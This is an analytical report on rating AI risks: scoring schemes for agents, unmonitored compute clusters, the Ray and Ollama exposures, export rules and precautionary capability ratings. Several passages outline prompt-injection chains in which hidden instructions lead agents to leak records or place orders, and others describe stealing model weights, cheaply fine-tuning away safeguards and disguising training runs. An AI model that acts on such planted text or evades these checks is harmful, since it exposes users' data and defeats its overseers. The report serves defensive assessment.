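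A is the degree of autonomy:

1. a person approves every action;
2. a person can intervene, but actions go ahead after a delay;
3. a person reviews summary logs every day;
4. people see only the exceptions;
5. nobody reviews individual actions.

T is the sum of the scores for the agent's tools, capped at 20. A read-only tool scores 0.5 if it reads internal data and 1 if it reads external data. A tool with reversible effects scores 2.5, and one with irreversible effects scores 5. R therefore has a maximum of 38. An agent is in Tier 1, the highest tier, if R is at least 28.5, and in Tier 2 if R is at least 15.2 but below 28.5.

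The limit on T keeps a long tool list from dominating the score. One of the 17 agents in the researchers' invented inventory has 60 read-only tools and little else. A plain sum (I × A plus the tool points) would give it 32, about as much as the agents in Tier 2. The formula gives it 9.2, which puts it in Tier 3. Even so, 7 of the 17 agents would drop a tier if their tools added nothing to the score.

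In the agent case, the impact score I is perhaps 8, because the agent can destroy or leak the live customer records, and A is 5. The shell and the database connection count 5 each, the repository 2.5 and the web 1, so T is 13.5. R is then 24 + 5.4 = 29.4, which is just inside Tier 1. A rater who scored impact one point lower, at 7, would get 26.4, which is in Tier 2.

After the repairs, developers still review the agent's code before they merge it, but the agent can no longer touch live data, which lowers I to about 5. The shell and the test database now have only reversible effects, so T falls to 8.5. R is 15 + 3.4 = 18.4, which is in Tier 2.

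The repairs improve the rating under both schemes, but the schemes rate an easier alternative differently. In that alternative, the company leaves the keys and the open shell as they are and only turns on a prompt for the developer to approve each command.

| Setup | AIVSS | Impact and autonomy score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent case as it stands | 9.9, Critical | 29.4, Tier 1 |
| Approval prompt only | 8.2, High (if it counts as partial mitigation) | 10.2, Tier 3 |
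| Sandbox and short-lived keys, untested | 7.9, High | 18.4, Tier 2 |
| Sandbox and short-lived keys, tested and reliable | 6.4, Medium | 18.4, Tier 2 |

Under the impact and autonomy score, the prompt lowers A from 5 to 1, which cuts the main term by four fifths. The agent drops two tiers but keeps all its dangerous permissions. This is too generous, because a developer who sees hundreds of prompts a day will probably stop reading them, and the score gives full credit for the rule whether or not anyone follows it carefully. Because the score multiplies impact by autonomy, an agent that can make trades with approval (10 × 1) also gets the same product as a fully autonomous agent that can do almost no harm (2 × 5).

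The short life of the new keys has little effect on either score. It changes only the persistence factor in AIVSS, and the impact and autonomy score has no term for credentials. Both scores fall mainly because the new keys give narrower access. Giving little weight to key life seems right for accidents, because an agent can wipe a database within minutes of receiving a key. A short life helps more against a thief who finds the key later, and a rater concerned about theft would have to record that benefit separately.

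Narayanan and Nagaraj also deal with agents that use one another's output, a dependence that AIVSS reduces to a single factor. They map the inventory of agents as a network. When one agent fails its tests, every agent that depends on its output, directly or through other agents, has to stop. In their simulation, a failure of the agent that executes trades stopped 6 others and left the remaining 10 running. An agent's tier doesn't affect this decision, because otherwise the riskiest agents could never run.

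### Scoring one action at a time

The coding agent in the agent case spends most of its time on harmless work, such as reading files, and only occasionally runs a command that could do serious damage. A single score for the whole deployment cannot tell the two apart. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score each action instead. A language model identifies the contexts in which the action takes place and the dimensions of risk that apply, such as privacy or fairness. It gives each pair a score s from 0 to 1, and a person checks the uncertain ones. The scores combine into a weighted sum called gamma:

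γ = Σ_d u_d × (Σ_c p_c|d × s_c,d)

Here u_d is the weight of dimension d, and p_c|d is the weight of context c within that dimension, with the context weights in each dimension adding up to 1. Dividing γ by the sum of the u_d and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100. In Satta Chiris and Mishra's sample thresholds, the agent may go ahead on its own below 30, some mitigation is needed from 30 to 60, and anything above 60 goes to a person.

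A weighted average can be low even when an action would be disastrous. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest giving 50 per cent of the weight to universal dimensions such as accountability and transparency, 40 per cent to industry-specific dimensions and 10 per cent to action-specific ones. Suppose the model scores a command that would permanently delete a table of customer records at 1, the maximum, on the action-specific dimension and 0.2 on all the others. The overall score is 100 × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) = 28, which is low enough that the agent is allowed to delete the table without asking anyone.

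AURA includes a second measure that would catch this. It is the weighted standard deviation of the scores multiplied by 200, and it shows how concentrated the risk is on a scale from 0 to 100. In this example the standard deviation is 0.24 and the concentration is 48. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend reviewing the outliers when the average is low and the spread is high, but their sample thresholds use only the average. A company using the scheme would benefit from a rule that sends any action with a score above, say, 0.8 to a person.

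Using a language model as the scorer makes it possible to assess thousands of actions a day. Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that such models invent facts and can change their answers when a question is reworded. The scheme also allows an agent to score its own actions, which is a more serious problem because the same hidden text can then mislead the agent both when it acts and when it scores.

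### Seven agents in the high-risk quadrant, one in the High band

Software suppliers often provide a bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, propose a similar list of what an agent may do, covering its tools, credentials, memory, approval rules and logs. From this list they calculate a score out of 100 with six inputs:

- the level of autonomy;
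- the risk tier of the most dangerous tool;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- exposure to outside systems;
- how long memory lasts;
- weak governance, such as missing approval steps, missing logs or overbroad credentials.

They applied it to 13 open-source agents. Seven were in what they call the high-risk quadrant (an autonomy level of at least A3 and a tool tier of at least T4), but only AutoGPT, with a score of 71, reached the High band. The average score was 53.5, and no agent was rated Low or Critical.

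The quadrant uses two of the six inputs and requires only that each pass a minimum. The score also includes the other four, so an agent with dangerous tools and considerable freedom can still get a mid-range score if it handles no sensitive data and keeps no memory between sessions. AutoGPT scored highest because it exceeded both minimums (A4 and T5) and also had access to internal data. Scores are probably also lower because the corpus describes agents as their developers publish them, before companies connect them to their own customer records.

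The quadrant seems the better guide for deciding which agents to review first. An agent with autonomy and powerful tools can cause serious harm even if its memory is short. The agent in the agent case would almost certainly be in the quadrant, because nobody approves its commands and its shell can reach a live database. Dutta and Moharir do not give the weights or the limits of the bands, so an auditor cannot work out the agent's score from their paper. Narrower credentials would lower the score. The effect of a sandbox is less clear, because the inventory has a field for it but the researchers do not list it among the factors that affect the score.

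Dutta and Moharir also calculated a second score with a different formula. The two scores ranked the agents in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave the same label to only 6 of the 13 (46 per cent). The first score put 12 of the 13 agents in two bands, Moderate and Elevated, so assigning those two labels by coin toss would also be expected to produce about 6 matches. They accept that human reviewers need to calibrate the labels, and recommend using the score only for triage and for detecting changes.

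### Whether anyone could see the damage and stop it

The schemes above mostly rate what an agent could do before anyone responds. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) assumes that incidents will happen and uses two criteria, neither with a numerical scale, for how well an organisation could handle one. Observability is how far people can follow the system's decisions, internal state and data flows as it runs. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects without shutting everything down.

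Ideally, a system is both observable and controllable, and one that is neither is "unmanaged". People have limited control if they can see a problem but cannot intervene. If they can intervene without seeing the cause, they tend to stop far more than necessary.

In one of the institute's invented scenarios, a company's planning agent reads a report that contains a hidden instruction and orders a shipment in the middle of the night. Without records, the company, its supplier and the model's developer cannot agree on what went wrong, and the company goes back to manual planning. With good monitoring and control, the system blocks the bad order and the rest of the work continues.

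The company in the agent case can stop any session, but it has no full record of the agent's commands. If it learned that a popular website had been carrying hidden instructions, it could not tell which of its 3,000 sessions had followed them, so it would have to stop all 60 developers' agents and replace every key. The sandbox and short-lived keys improve controllability, because staff can discard one session at a time and the keys expire by themselves, but they do not improve observability. A complete command log would be the natural next fix. In AIVSS, it would lower the opacity factor from 0.5 to 0 but reduce the score by less than a tenth of a point, so a rater who relied on that score alone would have little reason to ask for a log.

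### Do the scores predict harm?

Nobody appears to have tested any of these schemes against harm that happened later. Narayanan and Nagaraj used a simulated inventory, and Dutta and Moharir ran no live attacks. OWASP is still waiting for data on how well safeguards work in practice.

Some published results are weaker than they sound. Dutta and Moharir report that their inventory reveals 100 per cent of the risk categories they considered, compared with 10.5 per cent for an ordinary software list, but they chose the categories and designed the inventory's fields to match. Their software also detected all 33 changes they made to the agents' declared permissions. This is useful when a developer adds a tool and declares it, but the software would not detect a tool that nobody declared, such as stored keys that an agent finds on a developer's machine.

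To test a scoring method properly, researchers would have to score many deployments, wait a year and check whether those with high scores had more incidents. If 5 per cent of high-scoring agents and 1 per cent of low-scoring ones caused an incident each year, researchers would need about 280 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to find the incidents, many of which companies don't notice. If owners repaired the highest-scoring agents first, as they should, those agents might cause fewer incidents than the rest, which would make a good scoring method look useless.

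Staged attacks would give an answer sooner. Researchers could plant the same harmless hidden instruction where 100 scored agents would read it, then record which agents followed it and how far they got. This would show whether agents with higher scores follow the instruction more often and get further. It could not show how often real attackers will target an agent, which depends on who owns the agent and what it can access.

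## How should computing clusters that nobody monitors be rated?

The scoring schemes for agents start from a list of tools, but a computing cluster has no such list because anyone with an account can run any job that fits on the machines. A rater has to work out what the cluster makes possible. The rater also has to work out who lacks the knowledge to step in, because people use "unmonitored" for three different conditions.

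| Condition | Who can rate it | Evidence at hand | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company keeps no record of the jobs on its own cluster | The company and its auditor | Accounts, access rights, network traffic | A job log and tighter access |
| A cloud provider doesn't know who its customer is or what the customer runs | The provider, under a regulator | Payments, number of chips rented, traffic | Customer checks and workload verification |
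| A government doesn't know that a cluster exists | A government agency | Chip sales, electricity use | Registration and tracking of chips |

Any of these conditions can hold without the others. In the cluster case, the company knows all 150 account holders and the government may know about the building, but nobody can find out what the machines did last month because the log is missing. Smugglers could keep perfect job records on a cluster that no government has heard of. An auditor who writes only "unmonitored compute" leaves readers to guess which condition applies, and those who guess wrong will choose the wrong fix, such as registering the first cluster with a government agency when it needs a log.

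### What the machines could train

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. The chips spend much of a real run waiting for data, so a rater might assume 40 per cent of that speed. Ninety days last about 7.8 million seconds, which gives the 1,000 accelerators in the cluster case a total of

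1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has capabilities that pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning.

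| Accelerators | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 29 days | 9.5 months |

A single run on all 1,000 chips throughout the eight unlogged months would have reached about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly under the EU threshold. With 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast, it would have passed the threshold. But the run would have left no chips for 150 colleagues, who would have noticed. A run on a tenth of the machines might have escaped attention, but at 16-bit precision it would have reached less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

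The number of chips is a poor guide to training capacity unless fast connections link them. During training, the machines repeatedly exchange updates to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one full set of updates at 16-bit precision takes up 200 gigabytes. A link of 400 gigabits a second, like those in AI data centres, carries that in 4 seconds, while a home connection of 100 megabits a second takes almost four and a half hours. Engineers can narrow the gap by exchanging updates less often, but 1,000 chips in one hall still make a far better training cluster than the same number spread across 1,000 homes.

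### Why copies of an existing model may matter more

Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. Suppose the company's best model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte, so the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them can hold one copy and leave some memory for the computation. The cluster could run 62 copies. If each copy handles 50 tasks at a time, that is 3,100 agents working day and night, about 20 for every employee with an account.

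None of this would count toward the EU or Californian thresholds, which measure the operations used to train a model, not to run it. Somebody who starts with the company's weights also benefits from all the computing the company has already paid for. In the cluster case, a secret 90-day training run from scratch would probably produce a weaker model than the ones any job can already load.

Changing an existing model also takes little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. If the model uses 100 billion of its parameters at a time, further training on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, which 64 of the chips could finish in under an hour. That much training might be enough to weaken the model's safeguards.

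Copying the weights out takes even less time. A thief could copy 1,000 gigabytes in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. After that, the size of the original cluster hardly matters, because the thief can run the model elsewhere.

Severity in the cluster case therefore depends mostly on the weights. Without them, the intruder could still use the 1,000 chips to run models that anybody can download. The free computing might be enough for a large fraud campaign, but the intruder could do the same things with rented chips.

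### The open Ray clusters

Strangers have already taken over AI clusters on a large scale. The best-documented case involves Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI jobs across many machines. In late 2023, security researchers reported five weaknesses in it. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, fixed four. The fifth was that Ray had no login, so anyone who could reach a cluster over the network could run code on it.

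Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) explains why the company did not consider Ray's lack of a built-in login a vulnerability, or even a bug. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send it, so cluster owners have to keep strangers off the surrounding network. The company worried that users would rely too much on a built-in login and neglect network security. It conceded that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add a login later as an extra layer of protection.

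The argument is coherent, but it depended on owners having read the documentation. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reports that attackers had taken over hundreds of clusters, each with many machines, and used most of them to mine cryptocurrency. They had also copied files of scrambled passwords. They had access to keys for databases and paid AI services, and could have stolen or altered models. The weakness had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but its official entry was labelled "disputed". Many scanning tools skip disputed entries, so security teams that relied on those tools had no warning.

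Some of Oligo's figures need care because the firm sells tools that detect such attacks. Its figure of almost $1 billion is an estimate of what the affected machines are worth, not a measured loss. The start date is also uncertain. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, gives September 2023, but Oligo inferred that date from old records of an internet address, and the first mining program it found dates from February 2024.

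Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second campaign in November 2025, in which attackers used captured clusters to capture others. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* cites Oligo's count of more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count doesn't measure how many of these servers the attackers captured.

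The two sides still disagree about whether the missing login is a fault in Ray. NIST's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the US government's entry for the weakness, kept the "disputed" label after a revision in December 2025, although newer versions of Ray offer an optional login. Somebody rating a particular cluster doesn't need to settle this dispute.

A private network is not a complete barrier either. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* describes a different Ray flaw that could let a malicious web page reach Ray on the machine of a developer who opened the page. CISA reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw and gave US federal agencies three days to fix it.

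### Counts of reachable model servers

Several groups have scanned the internet for servers running Ollama, a program that lets people run language models on their own hardware. Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine unless the owner changes a setting, and it doesn't ask for a password.

Counts of open servers differ widely. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, recorded 175,108 servers over 293 days, but 36 per cent of them appeared only once, and about 23,000 produced most of the observations. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by the independent researcher insecurestack, counted about 25,000 in April 2026 with a search that had found 1,139 for Cisco Talos seven months earlier. Part of that growth may come from the search engine's better coverage. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the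 security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open servers on 10 November 2026. A rater who wants to know how many servers are open today should not use the 293-day total.

Rapid7 also checked the lists of installed models for signs of outsiders, and found them on 4,209 of the servers, or 55 per cent. The signs were markers that outsiders had left and models loaded from unknown addresses. A marker proves that somebody could write to the server, but not what they intended. Using a model that was already installed would leave no trace in the list, so the share of servers that outsiders have used may be higher.

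Strangers routinely visit open servers. These visits usually do only modest harm outside the owner's systems. SentinelLABS found mostly small, compressed models, and many of the servers are on home or telecom networks, where nobody could combine them into a good training cluster. SentinelLABS was most concerned about the 48 per cent of servers that advertise the ability to use tools, because an outsider might reach the owner's files or accounts through the model.

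Hijacked machines can also harm third parties. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes a campaign that has run since April 2026, mostly against outdated AI services. The infected servers mine cryptocurrency and look for more victims.

Broader counts need even more careful interpretation. Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 addresses running exposed AI-related software in July 2026, up 63 per cent in nine months. More than 40 per cent of them run a single tool for automating office tasks. The machines at these addresses don't necessarily have an accelerator, so the total is a poor measure of unmonitored computing power.

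Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that a scan by the security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers publishing readings from over 12,000 graphics chips, including H100s. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations, with an average of about 40 chips each. The readings show how busy a chip is but do not let a stranger start a job. Hundreds of the servers had a flaw that let a stranger crash the monitoring program, so an attack could leave an owner without working monitoring.

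### A rating for the cluster case

The evidence from open servers applies to the cluster only if outsiders can reach it. An auditor should test that first, because an open connection without a login would make intrusion close to certain. If only the 150 account holders can get in, an intruder would have to be an employee, or act through one, or use an employee's stolen password.

Raters can then use the military matrix even though nobody knows the likelihood. If the weights cost well over $10 million to develop, copying them is Catastrophic. Suppose raters disagree by a factor of 100 about how often one account is used to steal them, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year. With 150 accounts, the yearly chance of a theft is between about 1 in 670 and 1 in 7. The matrix rates a Catastrophic hazard High anywhere in that range. To get a lower rating, a rater would have to justify a figure below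 about 1 in 150,000 per account.

The other path is theft of computing time. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, somebody who steals the use of 100 chips for two months takes about $290,000 worth of computing, which is rated Marginal in severity. The table uses an assumed chance of 1 in 20 a year.

| State of the cluster | Path that sets the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| As found | Someone copies the weights | High |
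| Job log added, nothing else changed | Someone copies the weights | High, unless the log deters nearly all thefts |
| Only five accounts can load the weights | Someone copies the weights | Serious to High |
| Weights moved to a separate system, no job log | Someone uses 100 chips for two months | Serious |
| Weights moved, and staff read the log every day | Someone uses 100 chips for a day | Medium |

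Adding the log that the auditor found missing would barely change the rating, because a theft that takes 13 minutes is over before anyone reads the log. The company should first restrict access to the weights and limit how much data can leave the cluster, and start logging at the same time if it can. The log helps most against slower misuse, where it cuts the loss in the example from $290,000 to about $4,800.

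Moving the model weights off the cluster would transfer the hazard to the separate service that runs the models, so that service needs its own rating. It would answer employees' questions without giving them the files. The service is easier to protect than the cluster because it has only one function, while the cluster has to run arbitrary code.

Some records from the past eight months may also survive. The storage system may have recorded who read the weights, and the firewall may have kept daily totals of outgoing data. A transfer of 1,000 gigabytes in one night would stand out in those totals, but a thief who sent 33 gigabytes a day for a month might go unnoticed in normal traffic. Firewall totals with no unusual increase therefore make a past theft less likely but don't rule it out.

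A cluster with 10,000 chips and the same weights would still be rated High in the matrix. A government would worry more about the larger cluster, because someone could use it to pass the EU threshold in a month. A large cluster without valuable weights may deserve a high rating from a government, even though its owner would have no commercial reason to give it one.

### Customer checks, registration and workload verification

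The proposals for governments mostly address the second and third conditions. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes rules modelled on those that require banks to identify their customers. The US government would require providers of computing power to do the same above a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. The threshold would change over time to cover the most advanced AI development without affecting other customers. The paper also calls for enough expertise within government to run the scheme, and for cooperation with other countries.

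American export controls now include a narrow version of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department used to hold that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient checks its customers, to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

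A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a company headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, which would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations at 40 per cent use. A foreign data centre the size of the cluster in the cluster case would exceed the limit if it rented all its chips to one such company.

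Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips among linked sites, because it applies to the sites' combined total. Ignorance is also a poor defence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the listed countries and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) adds that the controls can cover services sold through intermediaries, so an operator may need to know who its customers' customers are. Parties to some existing arrangements have 90 days to obtain a licence.

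The rule is binding, but its legal basis may be open to challenge. WilmerHale point out that the department had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The licence requirement also depends on nationality, so a criminal group with no link to a listed country could rent 10,000 chips without needing a licence.

The United States has dropped its federal requirement to report large computing clusters. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required owners to report the existence and location of any cluster with a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, and very fast internal connections. The cluster in the cluster case is a hundredth of that size, so its owner would not have had to report it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU and Californian thresholds don't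 replace it, because they put duties on model developers rather than cluster owners.

Congress has considered a partial substitute. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* describes the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and reports that it had passed a House committee and had a companion text in the Senate's annual defence bill. Tracking would help a government find a cluster built from diverted chips but wouldn't reveal what the cluster was doing.

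Workload verification is meant to establish what a cluster is being used for. A provider can learn something about this without looking inside the job, because training keeps many chips exchanging data steadily for weeks, while traffic to a model that serves the public rises and falls with the time of day. A customer can disguise these patterns to hide a training run, but this slows the run somewhat.

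A stricter check would have the customer save the state of the model at regular intervals, so that an inspector could repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the stretches are false, repeating 60 of them has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). In a run of 1,000 stretches, that is 6 per cent of the work. The inspector would also have to account for every chip, since a customer could submit an accurate record of one job while running another on other chips. The American rules, as the law firms describe them, require information about customers and end use but no technical proof of this kind.

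### Objections to monitoring, and the replies

Critics of compute thresholds argue that they go out of date as training becomes more efficient. If the operations needed for a given level of ability fell by two thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ next year. The cluster in this report's example could perform that many in just over three months. Egan and Heim propose to keep adjusting the threshold. Lowering it keeps dangerous models in view but also brings in more ordinary users each year, so the adjustment cannot continue forever. The objection is weaker against measuring a cluster's capacity to run models, because the same chips can run more copies of a more efficient model, which makes a large cluster more hazardous.

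Most unmonitored clusters also do harmless work, which makes any alarm unreliable. If 10 out of 10,000 such clusters were being used for something dangerous, a check that flagged 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 5 per cent of the rest would produce about 509 flags, of which 9 would be right. A flag alone is therefore a poor reason to shut down a cluster, but inspecting 509 clusters is still much less work than inspecting 10,000. The Ray case also weakens the assumption behind the objection, because the clusters' owners were companies and universities doing ordinary work, and their good intentions had no effect on what intruders did with the machines.

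Privacy is a stronger objection to monitoring. A full record of a cluster's jobs may contain customers' medical questions or a company's research plans, which makes whoever holds it a target. Lava's scan shows that even monitoring data about hardware alone can leak. The best way to address this is to collect less data. For a cluster, a log of who started each job, which model it loaded, how many chips it used and how much data it sent out would support most investigations without revealing the content of any prompt. A provider could keep the same details about its customers and pass them to a government only when a customer crosses a threshold.

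Identity checks also fail when criminals use somebody else's identity. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on attackers who run AI models through companies' stolen cloud accounts and resell the access. Even a perfect check of the original customer would not have revealed them. In one case, an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. That averages over 17 calls a second, which a provider could notice without reading any of them. A spending limit would have stopped the attack sooner. Other thieves first test stolen keys with requests too small to set off an alert, so a provider that watches only for spikes won't learn of the theft until the heavy use begins.

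## When should a rater assume the worst credible outcome?

In the cluster case, raters could disagree by a factor of 100 about the likelihood of theft and still arrive at High. For other hazards, the choice of estimate can change the rating. If the defensible estimates run from negligible to alarming, the rater can choose a middle value or assume the worst. Assuming the worst produces a precautionary severity rating, which is set by the worst credible outcome because the evidence is too thin to rule it out. CVSS works this way when a rater leaves the threat field blank, and a severity override builds a similar assumption into a risk matrix.

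A rater can assume the worst credible outcome without predicting it. An auditor who rates the coding agent by a leak of all 200,000 customer records may still think, as the company's staff do, that the chance of a leak this year is about 1 in 200, but doesn't lower the severity rating because of that guess.

Nor does the rater look for the worst event anyone can imagine. An outcome is credible if the rater can name the steps that lead to it and give a reason to think that each is possible with present capabilities. For the leak, the steps are:

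1. An attacker hides instructions in a web page that coding agents are likely to read.
2. The agent opens the page and follows the instructions.
3. It reads the stored key and copies the customer records.
4. It sends them out over its internet connection.

Anyone can do the first step, and the agent's access rights determine whether the third and fourth are possible. The second depends on the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports a test in which hidden text instructed a browsing agent to fetch private data and send it away. The agent resisted in 67 per cent of cases. The test used an older model without its other defences, so the figure is a poor estimate for today's coding agent, but it shows that the step is possible.

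The auditor can rule out a citywide blackout as a credible outcome because the agent has no connection to a power grid and no credentials for one. The auditor would have to reconsider if the company sold control software to a grid operator.

Ziosi and colleagues describe similar chains for ransomware, in which criminals use AI to collect email addresses, write the malware and compose the phishing messages. They also warn that a frontier AI risk may consist of several interacting scenarios, none of them dominant. A rater who has found the worst path should therefore also check whether several milder ones pose a greater risk together.

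### When a safeguard pays for itself

The usual argument for precaution compares the cost of a safeguard with the loss it would prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would certainly prevent a loss of $500 million. It pays if the chance p of that loss, over the period the $2 million covers, satisfies

p × $500 million > $2 million, or p > 0.4 per cent.

Thin evidence can rarely rule out a 0.4 per cent chance of loss. Ruling it out with 95 per cent confidence takes about 750 trials without a loss, such as 750 similar companies that each went a year unharmed.

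The decision depends on the average probability of the loss across everything the rater thinks possible, weighted by how likely each possibility is. Careless versions of the argument treat a failure to rule out a 0.4 per cent chance as proof that the chance is that high. Suppose a rater sees a 90 per cent chance that the path is practically closed and a 10 per cent chance that it is open, in which case the loss has a 5 per cent probability. The average is 0.5 per cent, which is above 0.4 per cent, so the safeguard is worthwhile even though the rater thinks it will most likely prove unnecessary. If the rater sees only a 1 per cent chance that the path is open, the average is 0.05 per cent and the safeguard is not worthwhile, even though the rater still hasn't ruled out an open path.

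The threshold also moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Chance of loss above which the safeguard pays |
|---|---|
| Loss of $500 million, safeguard always works | 0.4% |
| Loss of $5 billion | 0.04% |
| Loss of $50 million | 4% |
| Loss of $500 million, safeguard stops 41% of attackers | 1% |
| The same, and the safeguard causes $6 million of harm elsewhere | 4% |

The loss figure is the easiest to abuse, because a rater who wants a particular safeguard can always justify it by making the figure ten times larger. The remedy is to derive the figure from the path, for instance from the number of records the key opens, and to reject any figure without a derivation.

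Safeguards also tend to work less well than a single test score suggests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would be refused every time in only 41 per cent of cases, the figure shown in the table. The real figure should be better because OpenAI has other layers of defence behind the refusals, but a skilled attacker's attempts are not independent.

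The last row accounts for harm the safeguard itself causes. A filter that blocks attackers may also block people who repair software, leaving flaws unfixed. In this row, the partial protection and the side effect together make the threshold ten times as high as in the first row.

Sometimes the rater can avoid these difficulties. In the agent case, removing the database key might take $5,000 of staff time. That is worth spending if the chance of a $20 million leak is above 0.025 per cent. Even the lowest plausible estimate is higher, at 0.05 per cent (1 in 2,000), so the company should remove the key. A sandbox that costs $150,000 a year to build and run would be worth the money above 0.75 per cent, which is in the middle of the plausible range. That decision therefore depends on the estimate, and on the other accidents a sandbox would prevent.

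### Three precautionary ratings by AI developers

The companies that build the most capable models have used this reasoning in public at least three times, always about what a model might enable people to do.

The first was in May 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time required safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic switched these safeguards on for Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tried before.

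Anthropic also gave two practical reasons. It wanted the safeguards ready before a model definitely required them, and it expected to need practice. It also pointed out that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to the threshold, which is when the decision is most urgent.

The company did not apply this reasoning to every model and safety level. It concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next level, ASL-4, and that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, was not close to the ASL-3 threshold.

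OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use a computer, as High capability in biology. A model at that level could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, though OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A Critical capability also requires safeguards during development.

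The evidence was mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on a virology test. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, while its predecessor averaged 1.5. Seven invited experts thought it could greatly speed up graduate students' work. They also thought that inexperienced users would still lack laboratory skill and judgement, and that some of the agent's mistakes could set people back by months.

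OpenAI chose the High rating because small gains can add up. It observed that each recent gain looked minor by itself, but that a series of them could carry a model over the threshold. A company that only compares each model with the previous one may never find a release that justifies raising the rating. *Risky Business*, by the security non-profit NTI, praises the decision and recommends that other developers also rate High without definitive evidence.

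The third case, from February 2026, has the most explicit method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists three skills that the company found in every severe cyberattack it had analysed: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. Each skill has its own test. Passing all three is necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because the tests lack the active defenders and clutter of a real network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out a High rating and treated the model as High.

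This gives "cannot rule out" a definite meaning. Without one, a pessimistic enough rater could never rule anything out. But chance still affects the results. The preceding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency, scoring 87 per cent on the test used as a proxy for it, while the new model scored 90. With 34 exercises run three times each, that is a difference of about three runs, which could easily be chance. Companies whose models score close to a threshold can expect some of their ratings to depend on luck.

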